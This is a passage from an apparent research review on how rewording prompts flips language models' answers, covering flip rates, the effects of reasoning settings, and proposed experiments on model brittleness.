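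Their other results show that models sometimes made different choices when the same prompt was repeated. Over four runs at the lowest reasoning setting, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K3 each did this on 35% of the scenarios. More reasoning usually reduced the inconsistency. For MiniMax M3, the share of scenarios with differing choices fell from 75% to 16%. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it was 8% both without reasoning and at the highest setting. Because the repeated prompts were identical, these results don't show whether reasoning also makes models less sensitive to rewording.

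### Models from the second half of 2026

There is little evidence on how superficial changes affect the newest models. *AlienBench* (2026) measures how novel a model's ideas are when it invents life on another world. One model's average score was 5.16 with the standard prompt and between 5.27 and 7.97 with five alternative prompts, so wording affected what this model wrote. But the task is open-ended and has no correct answer, so the test can't measure answer flips.

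*When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (2026) gave models the same logical problem in formal notation and in scientific prose. Claude Opus 4.8 found the target solution in every formal case. When it had to turn the prose into formal statements first, it succeeded in 56% of cases, and further guidance raised this to 69%. The switch to prose affected the three Claude models tested, including Claude Opus 5, more than the three GPT models, though two of the GPT models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, solved only 73% of the formal cases. This is a borderline case of a superficial change, because the underlying problem is the same but extracting it from the prose is additional work.

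### Smaller averages and the flips that remain

A lower flip rate can mean that a model is uncertain about fewer questions, rather than that it is more stable when uncertain. Suppose a small model is nearly undecided on 40 of 100 questions and a large model on 10. If rewording flips a quarter of those answers in each model and no others, the flip rate is 10% for the small model and 2.5% for the large one, even though both are equally stable when nearly undecided.

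Testing several rewordings of each question makes this easier to see. If each rewording has an independent 25% chance of flipping an undecided answer, at least one of ten will flip it 94% of the time. The large model would then flip on about 9 of its 10 difficult questions, even though a single rewording changes only 2.5% of its answers. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) points out that most studies choose paraphrases for their equivalence and variety, not for how well they expose errors. Such studies can miss the wordings on which a model fails.

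Results on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, show why average accuracy isn't enough to measure brittleness. *LANTERN* found that doubling letters in words caused no significant change in accuracy on GPQA, but Romanou and colleagues found that more than half of the variance in right and wrong answers came from changes within questions. They suggest that the models have largely mastered the subject, leaving robustness as the remaining difference between them. Guessing seems more likely on a test this hard, because a model that guesses afresh each time would have steady accuracy even as its answers changed.

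To find out whether larger models are more stable on hard questions, researchers could group questions by each model's own decision margin under the original wording, then compare flip rates between models at the same margin. The rates should be equal if size only widens margins, but lower for larger models at every margin if those models also respond less to wording. Neither *Brittlebench* nor the other size comparisons in this section made this comparison.

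### Predictions without a direct test

Results from code models with 7 billion parameters support the byte-level prediction, but nobody has reported the same comparison at the scale of a leading commercial model. The benefit might be small at that scale, because capable models already handle split words well.

The rare-wording and surface-cue explanations also haven't been tested against each other at scale. To do that, researchers would need to add wordings to the pretraining text while controlling whether a cue still predicts the answer. For the narrow-tuning explanation, Sadrieh's experiments show that more templates help small models, but the experiments don't compare extra variety in tuning with the same variety in pretraining.

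The predictions about reasoning would be the easiest to test, because most new models let users control how much they reason. But Li and colleagues used the lowest reasoning settings for their paraphrase check, Zhan and colleagues turned GPT-5.5's reasoning off, and *Brittlebench* ran GPT-5 with as little reasoning as possible. The o1-preview results show only that an early reasoning model still did better when the right answer was probable as text. A direct test would give one current model the same checked rewordings at several reasoning settings, with repeated runs of each. It would need both questions that require recall and questions that contain their own answer, because the explanation based on facts tied to one wording predicts that reasoning helps only with recall.
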